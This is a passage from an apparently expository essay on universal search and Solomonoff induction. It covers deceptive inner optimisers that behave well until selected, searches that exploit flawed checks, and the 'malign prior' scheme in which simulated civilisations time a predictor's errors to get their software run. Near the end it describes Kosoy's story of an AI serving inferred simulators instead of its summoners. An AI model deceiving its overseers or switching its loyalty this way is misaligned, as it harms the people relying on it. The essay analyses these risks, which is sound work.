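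This does not rule out safe self-improvement, because a test can avoid every bad change by also rejecting some good ones. The Gödel machine does this, but it rejects or never finds almost every change. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes freely, so it may accept bad ones. Moser and colleagues also show that if the test runs for a limited time and the number of proposals is finite, a search can reliably find changes that raise the test score. They then construct a chain of changes in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. The chain is artificial, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in practice.

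### Programs with unintended aims

Another argument concerns what a very powerful search would find. In *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines searching for a program that has predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search may find a program that has goals of its own and has predicted well only because doing so would get it selected. Once circumstances change, it might give predictions that serve its goals at our expense. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) analyses the same possibility in machine learning, where training may produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective different from the one it was trained on.

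Christiano blames "too much compute" for the problem in its idealised form. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question with him, explains why in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Given enough time to run, a short program can describe a powerful optimiser with a simple objective. Most simple objectives are not the ones people want, and many such optimisers would benefit from behaving well until they are selected. A search that favours short programs may therefore favour these optimisers.

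Christiano suspected that a search for the *fastest* program would be safe, because a program that first works out whether to predict well could save time by just predicting. Hubinger answered that the fastest way to handle very varied tasks may be to learn, and that the learning process inside the program might then pick a deceptive model. One commenter on Hubinger's post asked why the fastest program would learn a good policy instead of having it built in. Another noticed that the formal proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works for any property and only shows that two open questions are equivalent. Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, but thought that favoring speed might still help if the inner search did so too.

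Levin search penalises running time only lightly. It ranks two programs equally if one is 20 bits shorter but takes a million times as long. A short program that spent most of its time scheming would receive only a small penalty for the extra time.

Plain Levin search, though, cannot return such a program on any possible budget. Nobody has suggested that a scheming optimiser fits into 7 bytes, or 46. Because of the constant, the argument applies only to a search with far more computing power than the universe has, so it does not predict what any universal search we could run would return. It may still apply to trained models, which are large enough to contain an optimiser, but whether training favours one is a separate question. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the worry is much weaker for trained models, because a modern network has a fixed amount of computation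 per output and training does not strongly favour short descriptions. Universal search provides no evidence for either side of that dispute.

The danger also depends on what we keep from the search. If we want a factor of m, we can check the factor and throw away the program that found it, whatever its aims were. The program's aims matter a great deal if we keep it and rely on it for answers we cannot check.

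### The missing checker

Levin search stops at the first output that passes a check, so the check must be both fast and correct. Hutter's algorithm needs a formal specification instead, and Hutter says that for "poorly specified problems" his theorem "does not help at all". A learned prior doesn't remove the requirement. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* assumes a verifier from the start, and its guarantee that the search will eventually find a correct solution depends on that assumption.

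If the check has a flaw, the search will find the exploit that takes the least computation to reach. If the shortest program that fools the check is 10 bits shorter than the shortest one that solves the problem, and equally fast, Levin search gives the program that fools the check 1,024 times as much time. Guided search has a similar problem. If one in a million of a model's proposals is right, and the check passes all of these but also one in a thousand of the wrong ones, then only about one accepted proposal in a thousand is right. More computing power produces accepted proposals faster but doesn't change that proportion.

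For alignment, the check would have to determine whether an AI system will pursue the aims people intend in the situations it will meet. Nobody knows how to write such a check, and behavioural tests are no substitute if the system can recognise them. Developers can instead ask people to judge the system's outputs. A person who spends one minute on each output can judge about 120,000 in a working year, so this kind of search is practical only if the model already produces good answers with a probability of at least about one in 120,000. People can also be fooled, and debate is one proposed way to make their judgments more reliable.

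Some narrower safety properties do have good checkers. For example, engineers can state in a formal language that a program never writes outside the memory assigned to it, and a small proof checker can verify a proof of this, whoever or whatever found it. A guided search for such proofs can be very useful. But no one has managed to state "pursues the aims people intend" in a formal language, and a faster search would not solve that problem.

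## Solomonoff induction: bounded prediction error, unbounded computation

Unlike universal search, prediction has a built-in way to check answers. A forecaster gives a probability for the next observation and then sees what happens, so nobody has to specify in advance what a right answer looks like. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff showed how to combine the forecasts of every program. His method has one of the strongest guarantees in learning theory, but no computer can run it.

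### The predictor and its error bound

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one bit at a time. Suppose we toss coins to produce a random program for the reference machine. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)).

The sum runs over every program p whose output starts with x, except those that extend a shorter program in the sum. After seeing x, the method assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. Hutter (2009) notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that this is equivalent to weighting each computable hypothesis ν by 2^(−K(ν)) and updating the weights by Bayes' rule.

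Now suppose that a computable process μ, which may involve chance, generates the data. At step t, let m be the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, and let u be the true probability given the same past. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives this bound on the expected squared error, summed over all time:

Σ E[(m − u)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ).

The proof takes four steps.

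1. The mixture includes μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x.
2. Taking logarithms, log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ), however long x is.
3. The logarithm for a whole string is the sum of the logarithms for its bits. In expectation, each of these is the relative entropy between the true forecast and the predictor's, a measure of how far apart they are. In natural logarithms, the total relative entropy is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2.
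4. For a single bit, the relative entropy is at least 2(m − u)². Dividing by 2 gives the bound.

*Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the argument from bits to larger alphabets and to priors over other lists of hypotheses, with ln(1/w) replacing K(μ) ln 2, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

Step 2 also holds whether or not μ generated the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses this to compare the mixture with any forecaster it contains. If a forecaster's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, then on any sequence the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, the mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit of loss, because the mixture gave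 the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so it makes at most 1,000 mistakes in total.

If K(μ) is one million bits, or 125 kilobytes, the total squared error is at most about 350,000. An error above 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 35 million. Making that many errors could take 13 months at one forecast a second, or 95,000 years at one a day.

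People who discuss this theorem often confuse three quantities: K(μ), the constant that comes from the reference machine, and the amount of computation. K(μ) is finite but may be large, because a full description of the process that produces human writing would have to include much of what people write about. If K(μ) were 10¹² bits, the bound would allow 35 trillion errors above 0.1.

### The reference machine

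*Realism about the external world* (2026) says the choice of machine matters little in theoretical practice, because theorists prove only results that hold for every universal machine. If a c-bit interpreter translates between two machines, switching from one to the other changes the error bound by at most 0.35c.

However, c can be as large as we like, depending on which universal machine we choose. For example, we can build a new machine from an ordinary universal one. On the new machine, any program that begins with 0 prints a million zeros and then prints ones forever. A program that begins with 1 runs on the ordinary machine, but only if its next 1,000 bits are all ones. The new machine is still universal. After a million zeros, the hypothesis that ones come next has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 2^(−1001). The predictor therefore assigns a probability of almost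 1 to the next bit being 1, even though every bit so far has been 0. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines of this kind "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds that are "grue", meaning green until some date and blue afterwards.

Sterkenburg explains why the invariance of Kolmogorov complexity does not prevent this. The constant that bounds the difference in complexity between two machines is fixed only once we have chosen the machines. If we start with a particular sequence, as someone with a body of data does, and then choose the machines, its two complexities can differ by any amount.

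Defenders can reply that nobody would choose a gruesome machine. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, collect estimates of how much reasonable machines differ. Kolmogorov expected hundreds of bits, and Levin hoped for several tens. Bauwens and his co-authors suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by analogy with the interpreters that programmers once fit into a few kilobytes. The table uses 50 bits for Levin's estimate, 500 for Kolmogorov's and 100,000, the upper end of the range, for the third.

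| Difference between machines | Added to the bound on total squared error | Possible change in a hypothesis's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 17 | a factor of 10¹⁵ |
| 500 bits | 173 | a factor of 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 100,000 bits | 35,000 | a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰³ |

Even the largest of these adds only a tenth to the error bound in the million-bit example. The choice among reasonable machines therefore matters little to a forecaster with plenty of data. But an argument that relies on the prior probability of one hypothesis can change completely with the machine. Levin made the same point when he wrote that only tens of bits are acceptable where complexity appears in an exponent.

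Few people have worked out such constants exactly. One theorem states that describing two objects takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing the first and then using it to describe the second. In the discussion thread *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem* (Leuenberger, 2024), the computer scientist John Tromp gives that constant as 2,872 bits for a machine based on the programming language LISP and 784 bits for his own, simpler machine.

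The constant c matters even more for predictors that only approximate the ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to match one machine's mixture and tested on hypotheses drawn from another machine's prior. The guarantee keeps its form, but its constants may grow exponentially with c. The two machines' normalised weights for a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about 10⁶⁰ when c is 100.

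An agreed "natural" machine would settle the matter, and Hutter considers finding one the most important open problem in the theory, and probably the hardest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on a simple machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still write programs in any language they liked, but would have to count its interpreter as part of their background knowledge. This makes the assumptions visible, but agreeing on a machine does not show that its measure of simplicity suits the world.

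Averaging over universal machines does not avoid the need to choose one either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that a weighted mixture of the priors of all universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. Young sees this as a partial answer to Hutter's problem, since it shows that a class of machines that arbitrary weights can produce is not privileged.

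The choice of universal machine sometimes affects more than constants. A string is random if no shorter program prints it. For some universal machines, a computer that can look up which strings are random can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, in polynomial time. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructs a universal machine for which this lookup is not enough to solve the halting problem in polynomial time.

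### Why no computer can run it

The third quantity is the amount of computation, and no finite amount is enough to calculate M(x) exactly. M(x) is a sum over all programs, and even small programs can run for a very long time before they print anything. Among two-symbol Turing machines that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, the longest-running five-state machine takes 47,176,870 steps, and the longest-running six-state machine takes more than a tower of fifteen tens (10^10^...^10). We can approximate M(x) by running more programs for longer, and the estimate will only rise, but we can't compute how close it is to the true value.

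A forecast is a ratio of two such estimates, which makes it even harder to compute. Sterkenburg shows that more computing time can move the ratio away from the right value. The approximations do converge to that value, but nobody can tell when they are close.

A 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam shows why better programming cannot make Solomonoff induction computable. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down the bit given the lower probability. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better than a coin toss on it, so its total error is infinite. A predictor with a finite error bound for *every* computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

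Running an approximation for a while and then using its answer does not avoid the problem. The stopping rule must be computable for anyone to use it, and Sterkenburg points out that a computable rule makes the result a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Speed priors

A speed prior gives up some of this generality by reducing a program's weight according to its running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse two of them. If t(p, x) is the time program p takes to print x, their own prior is

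S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)) / t(p, x),

which is the same trade-off between length and time as in Levin search. Schmidhuber's earlier version, S_Fast, is proportional to a sum with 2^(−2·l(p)) in the numerator, up to a constant factor, so it penalises length twice as heavily.

They prove a loss bound for S_Kt that covers any process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. Suppose that each forecast can lose at most 1, and that a forecaster who knows the true process expects to lose L over n steps. The extra loss from using S_Kt is then at most

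2D + 2√(L · D), where D = O(log n).

The constant hidden in D depends on the process, but we can work it out for a predictable sequence. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps. Its weight is 2^(−1000)/n², so the predictor makes at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n mistakes. After 10¹² bits this bound is about 1,080, compared with 1,000 for Solomonoff induction, so the predictor loses very little accuracy.

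The computing time is much worse. For a past of n bits, Filan and colleagues give algorithms that approximate S_Fast in time exponential in n and S_Kt in doubly exponential time. They also prove that neither can be approximated in polynomial time in general. If some program can print the sequence in polynomial time, approximating S_Fast takes polynomial time and approximating S_Kt takes exponential time.

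That polynomial has a hidden constant of about 2^(2·l(p)). For the 1,000-bit program, a single forecast with S_Fast would take more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps. A forecast that used the 2⁸⁶ operations of a large training run could cover programs of at most 28 bits, if those programs ran for 2³⁰ steps. S_Kt has the better loss bound but needs far more computation. The algorithm in the proof takes roughly 2^(20,000,000) steps to approximate S_Kt within 10 per cent on a sequence that a 10-bit program prints in 1,000 steps.

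Putnam's argument partly explains why so much computation is needed. A predictor that learns every sequence computable in polynomial time cannot itself run in polynomial time. If it did, the sequence that defeats it would also be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor would have to learn it. Vladimir Vovk avoided this in 1989 by fixing the polynomial in advance, along with a limit on how much of a program the process may use. His predictor runs in polynomial time but succeeds only within those limits. A usable predictor requires some such restriction, which is an assumption about the world.

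### When the errors come

The theorem does not limit when these errors occur. No single error can exceed 1, and a K(μ) of three bits is enough for the bound to allow an error of that size. In the million-bit example, the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors of size 1. A forecaster that has been right for a decade could still make one at the worst possible moment without violating the theorem.

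Past success reduces the bound on future error, but only as far as it raises the weight of the true hypothesis. At any step, the bound on total future squared error is 0.35 · log₂(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's weight at that step. We cannot calculate this bound to use it as a safety margin, because we do not know which hypothesis is true and nobody can compute its weight exactly.

Data cannot separate two hypotheses that have made the same forecasts so far. For any true program, there is a rival that makes the same forecasts until step n and then differs. The rival needs only about K(n) extra bits to specify n, so it keeps roughly 2^(−K(n)) of the true program's weight until that step. Hutter gives a matching lower bound, showing that on a computable sequence the probability of a wrong forecast at step n is at least about 2^(−K(n)). This probability therefore falls more slowly than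 any computable schedule with a finite sum, such as 1/n². The forecasts are worst at steps with short descriptions, such as n = 2⁴⁰.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) also gives an upper bound for a single step. Up to a constant factor, the probability of a wrong forecast at step n is at most 2^(2k − K(n)), where k and K(n) are the lengths of the shortest programs for the sequence so far and for n. If k reaches one million bits, the bound falls below 1 only when K(n) exceeds two million. That cannot happen until n is around 2^(2,000,000), so the bound is useless for any step that will ever occur.

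A large error can occur late even if the universal machine is not contrived. Suppose a process follows a simple rule with one exception, which takes 300 extra bits to describe and applies only in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Until they arise, the simple rule fits the data as well as the rule with the exception and has 2³⁰⁰ times its weight. Unless other hypotheses predict the exception, the predictor will be almost certain that it will not happen. When it does, the predictor makes one error of nearly 1 and then corrects itself. The 300 bits add only about 100 to the bound on total error.

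If a developer used such a predictor to approve an AI system's actions, its error might come the first time the system could do irreversible harm. Some programs might even describe agents that would deliberately choose when the error occurs. A bound on total error limits total harm when each error does little harm, but it gives no protection when a single error can be catastrophic. For that, a developer would need a bound on the error at each decision, or a way to recognise the dangerous decisions beforehand.

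### Whether there is one right way to learn

Some advocates think Solomonoff induction shows how everyone should learn from evidence. Hutter writes that the theory "presumably solves the induction problem", though he admits that the arguments have probably not yet convinced other scientists. The argument for this view is that the predictor does almost as well as any computable predictor on every sequence. This argument improves on Reichenbach's defence of induction by giving an explicit bound on prediction error instead of a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

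Sterkenburg objects that Solomonoff's predictor is compared with methods people could use but is not one of them. Theorists tried to repair this by widening the class to include hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. That class contains a universal mixture, but the forecasts calculated from the mixture can't be approximated from below, so the predictor again falls outside the class of usable methods. Sterkenburg adds that if we stop requiring computability altogether, a plain mixture of all computable hypotheses would do just as well and would be easier to interpret.

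He also questions whether the theorem supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. Convergence requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight, and many ways of assigning weights achieve that. The universal prior does give short programs better error bounds, but this doesn't justify favouring them, because every prior gives the best bounds to the hypotheses it favours.

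Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg replies that for *any* computable method, we can find a universal machine and a limit on computation under which the method counts as an approximation. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore excludes nothing until somebody specifies the machine. Agreeing on a machine would answer this objection, but the reasons for choosing it would then determine which methods are excluded. Young hopes that his hierarchical version, which learns from a whole dataset which machine to use, will suggest better approximations, but he concedes that they may be just as impractical.

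Advocates of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by pointing to convergence. Any two Solomonoff priors differ by at most a constant factor, so they assign zero probability to the same events. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability one, their forecasts will merge as data accumulate. Advocates answer the objection that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

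By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence, to which another prior may give positive probability. Suppose that forecaster A gives equal weight to a fair coin and to a source that produces only zeros, while forecaster B considers only the fair coin. After 100 zeros, A is almost certain that the zeros will continue for ever, while B still gives a probability of one half that the next bit is zero. More zeros bring A's probability for an endless run closer to 1 and leave B's at 0. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that whenever one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives zero, the first prior must also give some probability to this kind of permanent polarisation.

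A referee suggested to Neth that an advocate could hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to report its values. Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can hold a prior that it can neither represent nor act on. Advocates could also require all approximations to agree about which sequences are possible, but Neth points out that this would exclude some computable sequences from the start, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

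The second reply is less damaging than it sounds, because two forecasters who agree on a finite list of hypotheses and give each some weight will still converge with each other, and the usual log₂(1/w) bound will still apply to their losses. They only lose the claim to have assumed nothing. Neth accepts this, and notes that the dilemma is not a problem for Bayesians who already regard a prior as a personal judgment. But the dilemma does refute the claim that Solomonoff induction supplies a single, assumption-free method that people or machines could follow.

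### Whether a good predictor finds the true model

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not prove that the physical world is such a process. The theorem alone therefore does not show that a sufficiently good predictor must eventually arrive at the true model of the world.

The assumption matters when the data are partly uncomputable. Hutter describes a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it and the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. A child would soon notice the copying, but in 2009 Hutter did not know whether Solomonoff induction would learn to predict the copied bits. Two years later, he, Tor Lattimore and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a normalised version learns such patterns but the original can fail to.

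Even with a computable source, the theorem guarantees only that forecasts converge, not that the predictor finds the right model. Suppose two programs give identical forecasts for everything the predictor will ever see, and one is 20 bits longer. The shorter one starts with about a million times the weight and keeps that advantage forever, whether or not it describes what is happening. The two programs might disagree about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, but a passive predictor never receives evidence to choose between them.

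The predictors that people build are computable, so each of them also fails on some computable processes, however much data it receives. A broad mixture of feasible programs can still be a good predictor. If the mixture gives a 1,000-bit rule a weight of 2^(−1000), its total log loss can exceed the rule's by at most 1,000 bits. Over a long run, the mixture must therefore predict nearly as well as any simple rule it contains, even if it does not contain the true process.

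## The argument that the universal prior can be manipulated

The bound on Solomonoff induction's total error does not limit when the errors occur. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings might choose the timing. On his argument, some of the shortest programs describe whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who would have a reason to influence anyone who bases decisions on the universal prior. Mark Xu (2020) restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and most of the debate since then has been in blog posts and their comments. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a reading list on the forum LessWrong, has ten such posts.

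### How the manipulation would work

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might rely on such a predictor. They give it the data from a sensor and ask what a person in a sealed room will have written after thinking for a year. If the prediction is good, they get the results of a year's thought immediately. Christiano's argument concerns which program has the most weight among those that reproduce the sensor's data so far.

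1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He estimates that the rule, a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading out data take about 16 bytes, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The universal prior takes no account of running time, so evolution can take as long as it needs.
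2. The inhabitants discover that their universe has simple laws. They infer that some short programs simulate it and output what happens at particular places, and that they can control those places. Xu gives an example for our own universe: a program that simulates it and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. Anyone who can move iron to the Moon controls that output.
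3. The inhabitants simulate other universes, look for people who are about to base an important decision on the universal prior, and copy the data those people have collected.
4. They reproduce the copied data at the places they control. The program that simulates their universe then predicts the sensor correctly and keeps its weight.
5. When the important decision comes, they continue the data in a way that suits them. The sealed-room prediction might recommend running a piece of software that they designed.

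Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then change without specifying when to change. The program contains only the laws and starting state from which its inhabitants evolved, and they recognise the moment for themselves. Xu is responding to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because it also has to specify when to change.

It is more doubtful that the inhabitants could know what the program outputs. As one critic of Christiano pointed out, nothing inside a simulated universe depends on the output, so the inhabitants never see evidence of which places the program reads or whether a lit cell counts as 1 or 0. Christiano agreed that they would be guessing and would never learn whether they had guessed right. But they could use many channels at once, for example by building vast numbers of identical signals, and they would only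 have to guess right more often than a random reading rule would pick out one particular camera on Earth. This answers the claim that manipulation is impossible, but the inhabitants' ignorance still adds to the length of the program, because only some reading rules match their guess.

### Counting the bits

In what Christiano calls the intended model, the program simulates our universe and reads the sensor. It needs P bits for the laws of physics and the starting state, and S bits to find the sensor and read it. The manipulators' program needs U bits for their universe and C bits for an output channel they control. If they would attempt the manipulation with a probability of only 2^(−W), that adds W bits, and picking out our data from all the streams they copy takes another T bits. The manipulators' weight, relative to that of the intended model, is then

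2^((P + S) − (U + C + W + T)).

Nobody knows these quantities, but assumed values show which of them matter. Specifying one cubic centimetre in the observable universe takes about 288 bits, and specifying one second in its history takes about 59, for a total of roughly 350. The other values in the table are guesses.

| Part of the program | Intended model | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 300 | 300 |
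| Place and time of the sensor | 350 | none |
| Rule for reading the sensor | 150 | none |
| Output channel | none | 100 |
| Chance of an attempt, one in a billion | none | 30 |
| Choice among a trillion copied streams | none | 40 |
| Total bits | 800 | 470 |

The manipulators have a 330-bit advantage, so their weight is about 2 × 10⁹⁹ times that of the intended model. Both programs predict the sensor equally well until the decision, so earlier data doesn't change this ratio.

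How likely the manipulators are to try makes little difference. If the chance of an attempt were one in 10⁹⁰ instead of one in a billion, they would still be ahead by about 60 bits. Their advantage comes from copying only a trillion streams, so they don't have to specify a place and time. If they copied everything that any rule could read anywhere in a universe like ours, they would need the same 800 bits as the intended model to pick out our sensor. Their total would then be 1,230 bits, putting them 430 bits behind.

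Cole Wyeth (2025) explains the source of this advantage in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction does not assume that anyone is running the predictor on a computer. Under the prior, the data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the intended model needs many bits to specify a sensor on an inhabited planet. The manipulators need far fewer because they look only for inhabited planets where people make decisions.

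Running more simulations does not add to the manipulators' weight. If they run a trillion copies of our planet, picking out any one copy takes 40 more bits, so all the copies together have only about as much weight as one copy would alone. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's separate point that the manipulators could abandon each simulation after interfering with it and start another from an untouched copy. Some simulations would then match our observations however long we went without seeing interference.

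Charlie Steiner set out in 2022 to show that the prior was not malign, but changed his mind after making a similar count. Quantum mechanics may produce a huge number of branches containing slightly different versions of an observer, and he thought that picking out one of them could easily take 10⁸ bits. The manipulators save nearly all of those bits if only one person in the universe ever consults the predictor, but if all the other versions consult it too, the manipulators lose their advantage because they need as many bits as the intended model to pick out one version. Steiner concluded that the first person to base a crucial decision on such a predictor could not trust it, but that it would probably be safe if everyone like that person used it.

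### A harmless program with the same advantage

A program can concentrate on important data without a civilisation. It could contain a direct definition of "data on which somebody bases an important decision", generate streams that fit the definition, and continue each one honestly. If the definition takes D bits, the total is D + T. The manipulators also need the T bits, so the comparison depends only on whether D is smaller than U + C + W.

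In the example, U + C + W is 430. If the definition takes 300 bits, the harmless program has about 10³⁹ times the manipulators' weight. If it takes 500 bits, the manipulators have about 10²¹ times the harmless program's weight. The manipulators' saving on the sensor's location gives them no advantage over this program.

Christiano and his critic ended a long exchange with this comparison. The critic guessed that the manipulators needed 18 bits for intelligent life to emerge and another 18 for the output to begin late enough for them to control it. He allowed 40 for a correct guess about the channel, 15 for the decision to imitate important data, and 5 for the later betrayal. That makes 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct definition, so the definition, which is harmless, would have 2⁶⁶ times the manipulators' weight. But he also gave a range for each guess, and with the lowest figures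 for the manipulators and the highest for the definition, the totals are 47 and 100, which would give the manipulators 2⁵³ times the definition's weight. He expected the errors in his guesses to be correlated, which makes such an extreme combination less likely, but his estimates do not settle which program has more weight.

Christiano argued that the manipulators' program would be shorter, because any rule that scans universes for important decisions has a simpler counterpart that scans them for signals a civilisation deliberately made easy to find. No one has written either program. The choice of reference machine could also determine which is shorter, since Levin hoped that reasonable machines would differ by only several tens of bits, and the margin in dispute is about that size.

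Xu notes that manipulators can concentrate on predictors whose reference machine gives their own universe a short description. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, so this would save the manipulators 20 to 30 bits. One proposed defence is to choose the machine using precise historical data, which would take a lot of computation to simulate. This might remove the saving, but in the example it would only reduce a lead of 330 bits to about 300, which would not be enough.

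In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, proposes a larger change. Her hypotheses describe the physical world without a rule that connects it to the sensor. The intended model in the example would then need 300 bits instead of 800, which would put it 170 bits ahead of the manipulators. Kosoy says this removes the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage but does not eliminate the hypotheses themselves. Christiano agreed that it would remove one of their advantages but doubted that it would solve the problem.

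### Charging for running time

All these counts apply to an ideal predictor that runs every program to the end. Xu suggests that a speed prior, which penalises long running times, might favour other programs over those of the manipulators, because a civilisation has to evolve, study physics and simulate other universes before it can predict anything.

If the prior simply divides a program's weight by its running time, the penalty is much too light to remove the manipulators' advantage. Each doubling of a program's running time reduces its weight by one bit. Suppose the intended model needs 10¹²⁰ steps, Lloyd's estimate for the universe, and the manipulators' program takes a billion times as long. The manipulators lose only 30 bits relative to the intended model and are still 300 bits ahead.

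A quick program that predicts the sealed-room thinker without simulating a universe doesn't do much better. The manipulators' total, including the time penalty, is about 900 bits. If the quick program takes 10²⁰ steps, its time penalty is 66 bits, so it can outweigh the manipulators only if it is shorter than about 830 bits, or 104 bytes. A useful model of a human thinker would surely be longer than that.

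A fixed limit on the number of steps is far more effective. Suppose that one program could use all of the 10²⁶ operations in a large training run. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that animals' nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the whole of evolution, which is 10¹⁵ times as many, without counting their environment. A program that had to evolve a civilisation from a simple starting state, and then leave it time to simulate us, would almost certainly reach the limit before it produced any relevant output. If a predictor instead used the same number of operations to try programs one by one, for one second each, it could cover programs of up to 56 bits and would not reach the manipulators' program, which has 470.

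The same limit excludes the intended model, because simulating our universe takes far too long. The programs that remain predict through approximations and learned regularities, as human experts do. Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether this makes the predictor safe. One pointed out that a mixture of all programs up to a given length and running time has its own version of the error bound, relative to every efficient predictor in the mixture. Another replied that a program with its own aims could stay well within that bound and save its false predictions for the right moment, and offered $400 for a convincing argument that the bound rules this out.

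The numbers support the second commenter. If the best efficient predictor is 10,000 bits long, the mixture's total loss can exceed that predictor's by up to 10,000 bits. A single forecast that gives the truth a probability of one in a billion adds only about 30 bits. The bound therefore permits a disastrous forecast, but it isn't evidence that a program with such aims is in the mixture or has much weight there.

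*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different problem about computing power. The manipulators exist inside one of the programs that the predictor runs, yet they must understand the predictor well enough to control it. This requires a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. Steiner describes a way to get such a gap in the ideal case, where the predictor is uncomputable. The manipulators simulate the users' universe only up to the first question, before the predictor's answers have affected anything.

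One reply to nostalgebraist about practical predictors is that algorithms for the same task often differ enormously in efficiency, so a program inside the predictor could be more efficient than the predictor itself. This is plausible if the program is a clever forecasting method, but much less so if it first has to evolve its forecasters. Another commenter in the same thread defends idealising the predictor until we learn whether real induction algorithms favour fast computations, and doubts that they always do, since theories in physics can take very long to run. But physicists compute their predictions with approximations, and a predictor that has to run its hypotheses can use only those that finish in time.

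### Networks trained by gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, not by listing programs and weighing them by length. The manipulators' program is short only because a small set of laws leads, after an immense computation, to a civilisation. A network with a fixed size and limited computation per output cannot carry out that computation, so it gains nothing from the short description. Steiner therefore thinks that, although the prior is malign, "it's not a big deal". He regards the problem as a curiosity unless somebody finds a device that computes the universal prior.

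A capable system might still reason about civilisations it cannot simulate, much as physicists reason about stars. Kosoy illustrates this with a story about wizards who summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it has its particular point of view and concludes that simulators in a simpler universe probably created its experiences. It then estimates what they want and serves them instead of the wizards. Kosoy thinks any sufficiently powerful AI could make the same inference if it favours simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. She therefore considers it dangerous to rely on limited computing power to prevent this.

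Steiner doubts that the being could work out what the simulators want. Simple laws do not produce creatures with simple desires, as our own universe shows, and he sees no way to learn how those desires would affect a prediction without running the simulators' universe. A commenter on Kosoy's review found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind, and suggested that an AI system could stop and ask its supervisors when such reasoning conflicted with its ordinary motives. Kosoy answered that a system that stopped at every small conflict would never act.

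If Kosoy is right, the danger does not depend on the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024) takes a similar view in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*: the part about Solomonoff induction contributes little, and a more general argument can replace it. A comment on Wyeth's post gives an example that doesn't involve weighing programs. Suppose an agent becomes convinced that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in simulations whose creators reward obedience. If it cares only about the direct results of its actions, it will obey, since it is probably in one of those simulations.

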